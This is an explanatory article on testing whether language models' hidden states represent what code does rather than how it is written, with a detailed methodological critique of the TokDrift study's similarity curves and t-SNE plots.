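# Using intermediate-layer hidden-state differences to test whether a language model represents code meaning independently of surface form

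## Code meaning, surface form and hidden states

A computer program has a behaviour and a written form, and either can change while the other stays put. The behaviour is what the program does when it runs: its outputs and effects, for every input. The written form covers names, spacing, layout, and the choice of one construct or language over another that would do the same job. These two Python functions differ only in written form:

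```python
def total_price(item_prices):
    total = 0
    for price in item_prices:
        total = total + price
    return total

def f(xs):
    s=0
    for x in xs:
        s=s+x
    return s
```

Both functions return the sum of the list of numbers they are given. Changing the plus sign in `f` to a minus sign alters only one character, far fewer than the renaming did, but makes the function return the negative of the sum.

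A large language model processes both functions as text. Its hidden states, the vectors of numbers it computes at each layer, might represent "adds up a list" in a way that is alike for the two functions above and different for the version with the minus sign. Or they might reflect only names and spacing. One way to find out is to run the model on a program and on an edited version of it, then compare the hidden states layer by layer. Li, Deng and Nie (2025) did this for renamed and respaced code in *TokDrift*.

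Here, code meaning is what a program does when it runs, and surface form is how it is written. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) strictly defines when two programs have the same meaning, and calls this observational equivalence. On every possible input, the programs must return the same value or raise the same exception, and have the same externally observable effects. If one halts, so must the other. Running time doesn't count, so a slow sort and a fast sort can have the same meaning. A meaning-preserving rewrite turns a program into an equivalent one, while a meaning-changing edit, like the minus sign, produces a program that is not equivalent to the original.

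In *Characterizing Robustness in Semantic Code Clone Detection*, Xu, Deng and colleagues (2026) describe the usual four-grade scale of surface differences between duplicated pieces of code. Copies at the first grade differ only in comments and layout. Those at the second can also have different names, types or literal values, and those at the third have altered statements. Programs at the fourth do the same thing but share hardly any syntax. The summing functions belong to the second grade. The lower grades measure resemblance and do not guarantee equal behaviour, because two copies with different literal values can easily compute different things.

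### Two ways of splitting code

A compiler or interpreter begins with a lexer, which splits the characters of a program into units according to the language's grammar. The snippets `x+1` and `x + 1` always give the same three units: an identifier, an operator and a literal. Whitespace separates units, and indentation at the start of a Python line carries meaning, but the lexer removes most other spacing differences before any later stage runs.

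Language models use a subword tokenizer. The common method, byte-pair encoding, starts from single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges pairs that often occur together in a large body of text, until it has a vocabulary of fragments, called tokens. Because the merges depend on frequency and not on grammar, one token may hold half a name, or a bracket joined to a full stop.

Li and colleagues give the example of `.factorial`, which one tokenizer splits into `.factor` and `ial`. Adding a space after the dot, which Python and Java both permit, changes the tokens to `.` and ` factorial`, with the space inside the second token. A lexer would separate the dot from the name either way. The space also corrected the model's translation of the program, which had defined a function as `comb` and later called it `combin`. This is one hand-picked case, so it shows only that the effect can happen.

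Renaming a variable can also change how its name is tokenized. Llama 3's tokenizer splits `sortedLst` into `sorted`, `L` and `st`, but `sorted_lst` into `sorted` and `_lst`. Vocabularies also differ between models. Llama 3 and Llama 4 share less than half of theirs, so the same rewrite can split a name in one model and leave it whole in another. Changing the surface form of code therefore usually also changes the number and boundaries of its tokens, and a comparison of internal states reflects both changes.

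### Layers, hidden states and where to read them

The model first looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding, and then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token's vector separately. Each block adds its output to the vector it received. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, therefore define a token's hidden state after layer *l* as its embedding plus everything that the blocks in the first *l* layers have added to it. The three models in their study have 32 or 48 layers and vectors with several thousand entries. A 40-token function in a 32-layer model yields 1,280 hidden states, so a researcher has to choose which to examine.

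Most current language models are decoder-only, so each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. An edit therefore cannot change the hidden states at positions before it, whatever it does to the program. But the last token's state can draw on the entire text. *Beyond Generative Decoding* (2026), a paper on sentiment analysis, gives this as the reason for treating that state as a natural summary of the input.

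"Last token" can mean the last token of the whole program or the last token of the fragment that the rewrite altered. Li and colleagues use the second, so in the example above they would compare the state at `ial` with the state at ` factorial`. That state contains no information from the code after the fragment. In the summing functions, the state at the parameter `xs` on the first line can at best contain a prediction that the function adds, because the loop has not yet appeared.

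The alternative is to average over all *T* tokens:

$$\bar h_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_t$$

Averaging hidden states over tokens removes the need to match tokens before and after a rewrite, but it also dilutes local changes. If an edit near the end of a 200-token program alters the states at five positions, the average moves by one fortieth of the mean change at those five. In a decoder-only model, the average also mixes states computed from unequal amounts of context, with early tokens having the least. Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026), in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, tested averaging on image captions by checking whether captions of similar images received similar vectors. Averaging over the prompt's tokens did no better than the best single tokens near its end. Averaging over text the model then generated did help, with an alignment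 score of 0.410 compared with 0.184 for the prompt. The handicap of early tokens comes from the architecture, so it should also apply to code.

### Difference vectors, cosine similarity and probes

Once the layer and position are fixed, the difference vector is a subtraction:

$$d_l = h_l(\text{after}) - h_l(\text{before})$$

The length of the difference vector between two hidden states is how far the state moved, and its direction shows which way. Cosine similarity, the other common measure, is the cosine of the angle between the two states, calculated as their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. A value of 1 means the states point in the same direction, and 0 means they are perpendicular.

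Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hidden state has only three entries and that the original summing function produces (4, 3, 0).

| Program | Hidden state | Difference vector | Length of difference | Cosine similarity to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (4, 3, 0) | – | – | – |
| Renamed | (8, 6, 0) | (4, 3, 0) | 5 | 1 |
| Minus sign | (3, 4, 0) | (−1, 1, 0) | 1.41 | 0.96 |

Distance and cosine similarity rank the two edits differently. Renaming moved the hidden state much further than the other edit did, but the movement was along the state's original direction, so it changed only the state's length, which cosine similarity ignores.

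A high cosine can also be an artefact of a large component that all programs share. For example, adding 20 to the third entry of every state changes the original to (4, 3, 20) and the minus-sign version to (3, 4, 20). Their cosine similarity rises from 0.96 to 0.998, but the difference vector is still (−1, 1, 0).

Measured similarities can be hard to interpret. *Residual Risk Assessment in Benign Code* (2026) compared several code models' vectors for vulnerable functions and their patched versions, and found cosine similarities typically between 0.97 and 0.99. The paper interprets this as a sign that patching preserves semantic representations. But a security patch is meant to change how the function behaves on some input. It seems safer to conclude that a similarity of 0.98 is compatible with a change of meaning, and that it can't serve as evidence until it is compared with similarities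 for edits whose effects are known.

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property from hidden states. The simplest kind is a direction *w*, and its score for a state *h* is the dot product *w·h*. With *w* = (−1, 1, 0), the original function in the table scores −1, the renamed one −2 and the minus-sign version +1, so a threshold at zero separates the two functions that add from the one that subtracts. Distance would wrongly separate the renamed function from the other two, and cosine similarity groups them correctly only by a narrow margin, 1 versus 0.96. An edit with difference vector *d* changes the score by exactly *w·d*, so a state can move a long way without changing the score if it moves at right angles to *w*.

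The researcher fits *w* on labelled examples and tests it on others. The results depend heavily on where the states come from. In *Model Internals Speak Volumes*, Dimofte, Bau and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict the next move of language models navigating small grid mazes. In one of the two models, accuracy hardly changed between layers 11 and 20. At every layer, however, accuracy was 0.12 to 0.16 higher at token positions chosen for their strong direction signal than at random positions. A probe may therefore fail because it was given states from the wrong place. Even when a probe succeeds, a flexible enough classifier may have learned the task itself, so experimenters need controls to rule that out.

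### Invariance, discrimination and use

Saying that a model "represents what code does" tends to conflate three claims that each need their own evidence. Invariance means that the hidden state barely moves when a rewrite keeps the code's meaning. Discrimination means that it does move when an edit changes the meaning. Use means that the model's output depends on this information about meaning.

Invariance alone does not show that a model represents code meaning. If a model's hidden state were the same vector for every program, all its difference vectors would be zero and all its cosine similarities would be 1. It would pass any test of invariance while representing nothing. A similar problem occurs in training image models. When the training objective rewards a network for giving similar vectors to two distorted views of one picture, the network can satisfy it with a constant output, a failure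 called collapse. *VICReg* (Bardes, Ponce and LeCun, 2021) prevents this by adding a term that penalises the network when the entries of its vectors vary too little from picture to picture. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review of how several disciplines use the word "representation", describes a most permissive sense in which any non-constant function of the data counts, so a constant hidden state is not a representation even in that sense.

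Discrimination alone is nearly as easy to achieve. An edit changes the tokens, and different tokens have different embeddings, so almost any edit changes almost any hidden state that comes after it. The raw text of a program already determines what the program does. Baker and colleagues make the same point about the eye. The signals leaving the retina contain the identity of the object in view, but they need a lot more processing before that identity is easy to read.

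Evidence that hidden states represent meaning independently of surface form would come from comparing edits that preserve meaning with edits that change it, where the meaning-preserving edits change at least as much text. In the summing functions, renaming changes every line but preserves the meaning, while the minus sign changes the meaning with a single character. A hidden state that tracked only text should therefore change more for the renaming, and one that tracked only meaning should change more for the minus sign.

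A model that has to write the next line of `f` must produce `xs` and not `item_prices`, so its hidden states must keep the names somewhere. The whole vector therefore shouldn't be completely invariant to surface form. It makes more sense to look for a direction, or group of directions, along which meaning-preserving rewrites produce little movement and meaning-changing edits produce a lot.

Finding such a direction would not show that the model uses it. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) found that during the training of Pythia-6.9B, a small open model, hidden states encoded whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural before the model's output reflected it. The direction that best detects a property may also be a poor one for changing it. Sadeghi and Becker compared probing with steering, which means adding a vector to the hidden states while the model runs. For truthfulness and sentiment,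 the best directions for probing and steering differed in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept. Evidence of use has to come from interventions like steering, because probing does not change the model's computation.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses three criteria for representation that Harding proposed in 2023. A pattern of activity must carry information about a property, the system must use that information for its task, and the pattern must be able to misrepresent the property. If a hidden state represents "this function is correct" in this sense, it should sometimes occur when the model processes a buggy function, and the model should then treat the bug as correct code.

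### Checking that a rewrite keeps the meaning

All of this assumes that the experimenter knows which edits preserve meaning. In *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators*, Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen (2025) found 94 supposedly meaning-preserving rewrite rules in 28 publications and took 39 of them from the shared code of four publications. They applied these 39 rules to C and C++ functions from Devign, a collection of real code with security labels, and read up to 20 rewritten functions per rule. They found that 23 of the 39 rules changed what a function did.

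One failure involved a function that declared a counter `i` once and used it in two loops. The rule moved the declaration into the header of the first loop, which left `i` undefined in the second. Such code is fairly ordinary, and the case is easy to overlook when writing the rule.

Hort and colleagues dropped a rule after a single failure, so dropping 23 of 39 rules does not mean that 23 in 39 rewritten programs were broken. Some rules also came from projects with other purposes, such as disguising who wrote a program, and were not designed for some of the constructs in Devign, including embedded assembly code. However, 20 functions is a small sample, so the 16 remaining rules may have undiscovered faults.

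Rewrite rules that look harmless can change what a program does. Swapping `a + b` for `b + a` is safe for numbers but not for strings, which `+` joins in order, and Python code often does not state which type a variable holds. Turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop fails if a `continue` statement skips the line that advances the counter. Mahmud and colleagues add that programs can inspect their own variables while they run, so even an unused assignment may alter behaviour. They attached conditions to each of their 14 rules and applied every rule wherever it fitted in three large Python projects, which together have about 43,000 tests. No test outcome changed. They describe this as evidence rather than proof, since tests cover only part of what a program can do.

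Suppose true rewrites move the hidden state by *m* on average and meaning-changing edits move it by *M*. If a faulty rule causes a fraction *q* of the supposed rewrites to change meaning, and these move the state as much as such edits usually do, the measured gap between the two groups shrinks from *M* − *m* to (1 − *q*)(*M* − *m*). A model that tracks meaning well would then look worse than it is, because the experimenter would have marked its correct responses as errors.

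Renaming identifiers and changing whitespace are among the safest rewrites, but even they preserve a program's meaning only under certain conditions. For example, a caller may pass a list by the parameter's name, as in `total_price(item_prices=[3, 5])`. Renaming the parameter without updating that call makes the program stop with an error.

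## TokDrift: comparing hidden states before and after renaming and spacing changes

Li and colleagues released TokDrift as a preprint in October 2025 and presented it at ACL, the main computational linguistics conference, in July 2026. They tested whether a language model's answers change when an edit alters how the tokenizer splits a program without changing what the program does. To look for the cause, they compared one model's hidden states layer by layer.

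### The rewrites, models and tasks

Programmers write multi-word names in four styles: `sortedList` (camelCase), `SortedList` (PascalCase), `sorted_list` (snake_case) and `SORTED_LIST` (SCREAMING_CASE). Java programmers mostly use camelCase for variables and functions, and Python programmers use snake_case. The study's six naming rules convert camelCase names in Java and snake_case names in Python to each of the other three styles. The rules change only capitals and underscores, so the study doesn't test how a model performs when names give no clue to the program's purpose, as when `total_price` becomes `f`.

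Another 18 rules insert spaces. The rewriting tool splits the program into lexical units and adds one space between two neighbouring units, so it never splits an operator such as `++`. Sixteen of the rules target particular pairs, such as an opening bracket followed directly by a closing one. They cover the ten most common pairs in the Java programs and the ten most common in the Python programs, with four pairs on both lists. The other two rules are wildcards. One puts a space between every operator and a name that follows it, and the other also separates operators from each other. "Operator" here includes brackets, dots and semicolons.

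To keep renamed programs working, Li and colleagues left imported names unchanged and updated any tests that called a renamed function.

TokDrift tests nine models, three sizes each of Llama 3, Qwen2.5-Coder and DeepSeek-Coder, ranging from 1.3 to 70 billion parameters. All are open models released before 2025, and much stronger ones now exist. The eight benchmarks contain 1,546 problems in Java and Python. In each problem, the model repairs a faulty function, translates a program from one language to the other, or describes a function in English and then writes code from that description. Tests score the resulting code. The models always choose the most probable next token, so the same input gives the same output, and any difference comes from the rewrite.

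The Java problems in HumanEvalPack were translated from Python and kept their Python-style names. Li and colleagues converted these names to camelCase and treated the result as the unedited program. The rule that changes camelCase to snake_case therefore largely restores the published names. If a model saw the benchmark in training, the rewritten version may be more familiar to it than the unedited one.

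### How often the results flip

The study's main measure, sensitivity, counts only the inputs that a rule actually alters:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{\text{altered inputs whose result flips between correct and incorrect}}{\text{altered inputs}}$$

A result is correct if the code passes every test. Sensitivity counts flips in both directions, so it can be high even when accuracy hardly changes. For example, converting camelCase to PascalCase in Java left Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's accuracy unchanged at 70.41%, but across the six naming rules, 8.27% of the model's results flipped.

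| Models | Naming rules: small / medium / large model | Spacing rules: small / medium / large model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 11.48 / 10.68 / 9.43 | 10.22 / 10.99 / 8.51 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 7.73 / 7.95 / 8.27 | 7.07 / 8.87 / 5.71 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 9.88 / 8.95 / 8.95 | 8.36 / 8.71 / 6.26 |

*Sensitivity in per cent.*

Sensitivity, the share of altered inputs for which correctness changes, averages 9.26% for naming and 8.29% for spacing. The largest model in each series was significantly less sensitive to spacing than the smaller ones, but size made no significant difference for naming. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the most accurate of the nine models, has an overall sensitivity of 6.09%, or about 916 of 15,042 altered inputs. Li and colleagues describe this as the share of cases in which the model "changes its prediction", but it counts only changes in correctness, so the wording of the output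 may change far more often.

Combining the study's accuracy and sensitivity tables gives a rough estimate of how many results flipped in each direction. The naming rules altered about 2,240 inputs per model and flipped about 207 results. The net loss was only three or four correct answers, so roughly 105 results went from correct to incorrect and 102 went the other way. The spacing rules altered about 12,800 inputs per model and flipped about 1,060 results, about 580 of them from correct to incorrect and 480 the other way. The two wildcard rules account for about half of the net loss from spacing. The largest single drop also came from a wildcard rule, when putting a space after every operator lowered Llama 3 8B's accuracy on Java from 43.15% to 34.88%.

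If renaming had made programs harder for the models to understand, most flips should have gone from correct to incorrect. The nearly even split suggests instead that the answers were borderline and that any small change to the prompt might have flipped them. Measuring how many results flip after an edit unrelated to the code, such as rewording the instruction, would test this. Without that measurement, the 9.26% flip rate shows that the output depends on surface form, but not that the model failed to understand what the program does. The evidence of real harm is stronger for spacing changes, especially when spaces are added everywhere.

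*Assessing the Impact of Code Changes on the Fault Localizability*, which covered ten models and more than 1,300 Java and Python programs, reports a much larger figure. In 78% of cases, meaning-preserving edits made a model miss a fault it had previously located. This is not comparable with a sensitivity of 8 or 9%, because the task is different (locating faulty code) and the measure includes only faults the model had already found, so it can only record losses.

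### Names that split differently

Changing a name's style may or may not change where the tokenizer splits it. The split moves between `sortedLst` and `sorted_lst`, for example, but if a tokenizer splits `itemCount` into `item` and `Count`, and `item_count` into `item` and `_count`, the split stays in the same place. Li and colleagues separated inputs in which the splits moved in at least one name from those in which none moved, and compared the largest model in each series.

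For naming rules, DeepSeek-Coder-33B had a sensitivity of 10.82% when token boundaries moved and 6.61% when they didn't. The gap was similar for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B (10.57% against 6.58%) and Llama 3 70B (11.21% against 8.13%). For spacing rules, the gap was smaller for the Qwen and DeepSeek models, but nearly five percentage points for Llama.

This fits the idea that awkward splits cause trouble, but the two groups of inputs probably differ in other ways too. A long program with 20 names is more likely to contain a changed token boundary than a short one with two, and renaming also changes more of its text. Capitalization also matters, because writing `triangle_area` in SCREAMING_CASE both splits it differently, into `TRI`, `ANGLE` and `_AREA`, and makes it an unusual variable name. A fairer comparison would match inputs by rule and by number of renamed identifiers. Odd splits alone also seem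 to do limited damage. *Broken Tokens?* reports that instruction-tuned models kept up to 93.4% of their performance when the same text was given a randomly sampled tokenization.

### From a changed fragment to a similarity curve

Li and colleagues looked for an explanation in the hidden states of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. They did the following for each place where a rule had altered a program:

1. Find the shortest run of tokens that covers the altered name, or the two symbols with the new space between them. Do this in both versions of the program.
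2. Run the model on both versions and take the hidden state of the last token in each run, at every layer.
3. Compute the cosine similarity between the two states at each layer.

The result for each rule is a curve showing similarity across the layers, from input to output. TokDrift reads the last token on the grounds that it summarises the whole run of tokens. There is some support for this in the case of names. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* cites earlier findings that models tend to store information about a multi-token entity at its last token, as with "Wars" in "Star Wars". It is less clear whether this also holds for a run of punctuation.

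The splits below, taken from the study, show which tokens the method compares. The symbol ␣ marks a space inside a token. At least the first split comes from Llama 3's tokenizer. Qwen2.5-Coder's tokenizer should produce much the same splits, because the two tokenizers split and merged names in the same number of inputs under the naming rules.

| Rewrite | Tokens before | Tokens after | Last tokens |
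|---|---|---|---|
| camelCase to snake_case | `␣sorted`, `L`, `st` | `␣sorted`, `_lst` | `st` and `_lst` |
| snake_case to PascalCase | `␣string`, `_xor` | `␣String`, `X`, `or` | `_xor` and `or` |
| Space after a dot | `.factor`, `ial` | `.`, `␣factorial` | `ial` and `␣factorial` |
| Space inside empty brackets | `()` | `(`, `␣)` | `()` and `␣)` |

For both naming and spacing rules, similarity is almost 0 at the input. It rises and usually levels off in the middle layers, then falls at the output.

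### Why the curve starts near zero

Li and colleagues conclude from this curve that the problem "originates in early embeddings", where the tokens don't align with the units of the programming language. But the method almost guarantees that the curve starts near zero.

At the input, a hidden state is just the token's embedding, with nothing from the surrounding code. If the last token is the same before and after a rewrite, the two vectors are identical and their cosine similarity is exactly 1. In every row of the table, the last tokens differ, so the method compares two different embeddings. Two random vectors with *n* entries have a cosine similarity of about 1/√*n* in magnitude, or 0.014 for 5,000 entries. Real embeddings are not random, and related tokens often have somewhat similar ones, but most pairs of different tokens should have a similarity near 0.

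The same would happen with an edit that changes the program's meaning. If the plus sign in the summing function were replaced with a minus sign, the comparison at the input would again be between the embeddings of two different tokens. The start of the curve therefore shows little more than that the rewrite changed the last token.

It also can't explain why some rules cause more flips than others, since the curves of harmless and harmful rules both start near 0. A difference in the tokens must enter the model at the embeddings, because the model receives only tokens, but the harm may not arise there. Testing whether it does would take an intervention, such as copying the hidden states at a chosen layer from the run on the original program into the run on the rewritten program and checking whether the original answer returns.

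### The rise in the middle layers

Li and colleagues explain the rise with the information bottleneck theory, which holds that a trained network compresses its input as it passes through the layers, keeping only the details that help with the task. Middle layers would then hold a compressed version of the code's meaning, in which `ial` and `␣factorial` are represented similarly because the difference between them doesn't matter for the task.

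Given this rise, the middle layers probably put split names back together. The embedding of `ial` has no connection to mathematics, and the token could also end "tutorial". For its hidden state to approach that of `␣factorial`, the model has to combine it with the `.factor` before it. But representing how a name is spelled falls far short of representing what the program does when it runs. All the naming rules keep the English words, so a model that recognised the words and ignored the rest of the program could produce the same rise.

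Shared context could also make the two hidden states similar. The two tokens occupy the same place in two versions of one program, and attention adds information from the preceding text to both states. If the altered fragment is the first in the program, that text is identical, which should make the states more alike whether or not the edit kept the program's meaning. For example, replacing `+` with `-` in the summing function changes its meaning but not the text before the operator.

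The rise may also come from a large component that all hidden states at a layer share, which inflates cosine similarity as in the earlier example. Suppose two states consist of the same vector *c* plus a part of their own, with all these parts perpendicular to one another. If *c* is *r* times as long as each state's own part, then

$$\text{cosine similarity} = \frac{r^2}{r^2 + 1}$$

Two hidden states with no common component have a similarity of 0, but adding the same component to both, twice as long as the rest of each state, raises it to 0.8. If such a component grows between the input and the middle of the model, the similarity curve will rise for any two tokens.

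The study has no comparison that would separate these explanations. Measuring the similarity between unrelated tokens at each layer would show how much a common component contributes. Comparing different tokens in the same place in the same program would show how much context contributes. Testing edits that change the program's meaning would show whether the middle layers distinguish them from edits that preserve it.

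The bottleneck theory is weak support anyway, because it concerns how much information about the input a layer retains, which cosine similarity doesn't measure. Two states can have a cosine similarity of 0.95 even when a probe can easily identify which one came from the rewritten program. The study's t-SNE plot of a middle layer shows difference vectors from naming rules separated from those from spacing rules, so the layer evidently still retains details of surface form. The 2019 paper cited for the theory, by Andrew Saxe and others, disputes it as a general account of deep networks. It found that compression depended on the type of activation function and had no evident causal link to how well a network generalised.

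The fall at the output has a simpler explanation, which is that the last layers prepare a prediction of the next token, and that prediction depends on surface form. After a program full of spaced-out brackets, a model should assign a higher probability to more of them. Sometimes the rewrite also changes the correct next token. The Java fragment `.*;` can form a single token together with the line break after it, so the model must next predict the start of a new line. After the rewrite, the fragment ends at `␣*`, and the next token is the semicolon. These two hidden states should differ near the output, however well the model represents the code's meaning.

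### Two rules that stay dissimilar

For two spacing rules, similarity remains low even in the middle layers. One adds a space inside empty brackets, turning `()` into `( )`. The other adds a space between a closing bracket and a dot, turning `).` into `) .`. Li and colleagues infer that the model treats the code before and after these changes as "semantically different", and say that models are most sensitive to these rules. If so, dissimilar hidden states would go with changed behaviour, which would be the study's best evidence that the similarity curve measures something important.

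TokDrift's behavioural results only partly match its hidden-state results. Apart from the two wildcards, the rules it names as having the most impact add a space after a dot, inside empty brackets, or before a semicolon that follows an operator. It does not name the `) .` rule, which applies only to Java and lowered accuracy there by an average of 0.16 points over the nine models. For Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the model whose hidden states were measured, the rule changed accuracy by 0.00 points. Changes from correct to incorrect answers and the reverse may have cancelled out, but these results don't show that the rule is especially harmful. Adding a space before a semicolon lowered the same model's accuracy by 3.36 points, yet TokDrift does not list that rule among those whose similarity stays low.

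Another possible explanation is that the rewritten code is rare. Li and colleagues searched GitHub, which hosts much of the world's public code, for the strings before and after each spacing rule. Limits on the site's search meant they could do this for only 11 of the 18 rules. They expected rules that produce rare strings to hurt accuracy more, since few such strings would have appeared in the models' training data. The Java figures are below, alongside the average change in accuracy over nine models.

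| String after the rewrite | Frequency compared with the original string | Change in accuracy, points |
|---|---|---|
| `) .` | 0.06% | −0.16 |
| `( )` | 0.14% | −1.09 |
| `) ;` | 0.57% | −0.07 |
| `++ )` | 2.90% | +0.16 |
| `) )` | 3.33% | −0.30 |
| `(` and a space before a name | 3.84% | −0.36 |
| `.` and a space before a name | 16.22% | −1.15 |
| `. *` | 21.35% | −0.37 |

Rarity predicts harm poorly. The space after a dot does the most harm, yet it produces some of the most common strings, with about 46 million matches. `) ;` is rare and nearly harmless. The rank correlation between the two columns is about −0.45, whereas it would be positive if rarer strings did more harm, though eight rules are far too few to conclude that rare strings are safer. For the seven rules with Python counts, the correlation is close to zero. Accuracy changes are a crude measure here because they include programs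 that a rule did not change, but TokDrift's sensitivity ranking also puts the space after a dot near the top.

Rarity is a much better predictor of which hidden states stay dissimilar. The two exceptions produce the two rarest strings of all the rules with counts. In Python, too, `( )` has only 0.09% of the frequency of `()`, and the next rarest string has 1.83%. A random pair of the 11 counted rules would produce the two rarest strings one time in 55. This is suggestive, but seven rules have no counts, and the pattern was noticed after the fact.

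Reading the model at `␣)`, a bare punctuation token that could close anything, seems a less likely cause of the low similarity. The rules that produce `) )` and `++ )` also end in `␣)`, and TokDrift doesn't report low similarity for them.

Rarity could keep the hidden states apart in two ways. The model may have seen `( )` too rarely in training to learn that it is an empty pair of brackets, and so represent the two versions as different code. Or it may understand both versions, while the state for `( )` also records that the formatting is odd. That would lower the cosine similarity without affecting what the model represents about the program's behaviour. The result for `) .` fits the second explanation better, since the hidden states stayed far apart while accuracy barely changed. One could test the two explanations by comparing `( )` with an equally rare string that does change what the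 program does, and checking whether both edits move the hidden state in the same direction.

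## TokDrift's t-SNE plot: what separate clusters of rewrites show

Cosine similarity reduces two hidden states to one number, so it does not show which direction a rewrite moved the state. To compare directions, Li and colleagues computed difference vectors at one middle layer of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, again at the last token of each altered fragment. They then plotted each vector as a point using t-SNE, a method for drawing high-dimensional data in two dimensions.

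Li and colleagues made three plots. In the first, naming and spacing rewrites form clearly separate groups. The second covers only the naming rules. The third covers only the spacing rules, excluding the two wildcards, which repeat the edits of other rules. The individual rules are distinguishable in both of these plots. They conclude that hidden states, especially in the middle layers, are "good representations of semantic information" and could help counteract changes in tokenization.

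The clusters in TokDrift's t-SNE plot are probably real, but they are evidence that the middle layer encodes surface form. It could do this whether or not it also represents what the program does.

### How t-SNE places the points

In *Visualizing Data using t-SNE* (2008), van der Maaten and Hinton set out to draw plots that keep near neighbours near. Their method first turns distances into neighbour probabilities. It centres a bell curve of width $\sigma_i$ on each vector $x_i$ and gives every other vector a share of probability that falls with distance:

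$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp(-\lVert x_i - x_j\rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(-\lVert x_i - x_k\rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}$$

The user controls the widths by choosing a perplexity. This is $2^H$, where $H$ is the entropy of one vector's shares in bits, and it acts as a smooth count of neighbours. Suppose a vector has three others at squared distances of 1, 1 and 9, and its curve has width 1. The shares are about 0.495, 0.495 and 0.009, and the perplexity is 2.09, for two near neighbours and a trace of the third. t-SNE adjusts each width until every vector has the chosen perplexity, so the curves are narrow where vectors are dense and wide where they are sparse. It then combines the two shares for each pair into one value, with $n$ the number of vectors:

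$$p_{ij} = \frac{p_{j|i} + p_{i|j}}{2n}$$

Next, t-SNE gives each vector a point $y_i$ on the plane and calculates a similar value for each pair of points, using a curve with a much heavier tail:

$$q_{ij} = \frac{(1 + \lVert y_i - y_j\rVert^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{k \neq l} (1 + \lVert y_k - y_l\rVert^2)^{-1}}$$

The heavy tail makes up for the lack of room on a plane. In ten dimensions, 11 points can all be equally far from one another, but on a plane only three can. Two points with a hundredth of the weight of a pair at the same spot would sit about 2.1 units apart with a bell curve, but about 10 units apart with the heavy tail. This opens gaps between clusters, so a wide gap on the plot can represent a moderate distance in the data.

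Finally, t-SNE moves the points in small steps to reduce the mismatch between the two sets of values, which it measures with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{i \neq j} p_{ij} \log \frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}$$

The penalty is large when close neighbours end up far apart on the plot, and small when distant vectors end up side by side.

t-SNE doesn't use the labels, which only determine the colours of the points. When points of one colour gather, something in the vectors must go with the label, but it may not be the property that interests the researcher. Van der Maaten and Hinton applied t-SNE to 400 photographs of 40 people, and for some people the ten photographs split into two clusters that reflected real differences in pose or appearance. Usually the head faced a different way in some of the photographs, or the person had put on glasses or changed expression.

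### TokDrift's settings

Li and colleagues ran t-SNE in scikit-learn, a standard Python library for machine learning, with a perplexity of 70 and 1,000 iterations. They set the starting positions with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions along which the data vary most. To speed up the computation, they used the Barnes–Hut approximation, which treats a distant group of points as one.

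The documentation for scikit-learn's *TSNE* suggests a perplexity between 5 and 50, but says larger datasets usually need more. The rules altered thousands of inputs, often in several places each, so TokDrift's perplexity of 70 seems reasonable. If a rule has fewer than about 70 points, their neighbours would have to include points from other rules, which could blur the rule's cluster. The documentation also warns that different starting positions can give different plots, because the KL divergence that t-SNE minimises has many local minima. Starting from PCA usually makes the overall layout more stable. Li and colleagues give only one perplexity, so it is unclear how much the plots depend on it.

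The width of the gaps between clusters depends partly on a software setting. During the first iterations, t-SNE multiplies all the values $p_{ij}$ by a constant, which pulls each cluster tight and leaves empty space for the clusters to move through. scikit-learn multiplies by 12 by default, and a larger constant leaves more space between the clusters.

### The case for the plot: a constant offset

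The best defence of the authors' conclusion runs as follows. Suppose a rule adds the same vector *r* to the hidden state whatever the program is:

$$h(\text{after}) = h(\text{before}) + r$$

If a rewrite rule adds the same vector *r* to every program's hidden state, subtracting *r* recovers the original state, including anything it represents about the program's behaviour. Every difference vector for that rule equals *r*, so the plot shows one tight cluster per rule. A shapeless cloud could mean that the rewrite moves each program's state in a different direction, in which case no single correction would work. On this view, the clusters suggest that the layer stores surface form separately from everything else and that one can remove it. Experiments on type prediction have used offsets of this kind to change a model's output.

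Real difference vectors will not be identical, so a more realistic description is

$$d_i = r + e_i$$

where $e_i$ is specific to one place in one program. If $e_i$ is small, subtracting *r* nearly restores the original state. If it is large, most of the movement remains after the subtraction, and that remainder may include changes in what the state represents about the program's behaviour. The defence therefore depends on how much of the movement a rule's vectors share, which is easy to measure:

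$$\text{shared fraction} = \frac{\lVert \bar d \rVert^2}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \lVert d_i \rVert^2}$$

Here $\bar d$ is the average difference vector for the rule. The shared fraction is 1 if all the rule's vectors are identical. If they point in unrelated directions, it is close to 1/*n*, which is nearly zero for a large sample. Li and colleagues do not report this fraction.

Even a shared fraction of 1 would not show that the layer represents code meaning. At the input, each hidden state is just a token embedding. If adding a space changes the token `()` into `(` and `␣)`, the difference vector is the embedding of `␣)` minus the embedding of `()`. That vector is the same in every program where the tokenizer makes this split, so the shared fraction is 1 and t-SNE would show a perfect cluster, even though no layer has processed the program yet.

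### Separation is not invariance

Separate clusters in TokDrift's t-SNE plot show that the middle layer's hidden states still contain information about which rewrite was applied. If the layer represented only code meaning, a meaning-preserving rewrite would leave its hidden states unchanged, so all the difference vectors would be zero and the plot would have no separate clusters.

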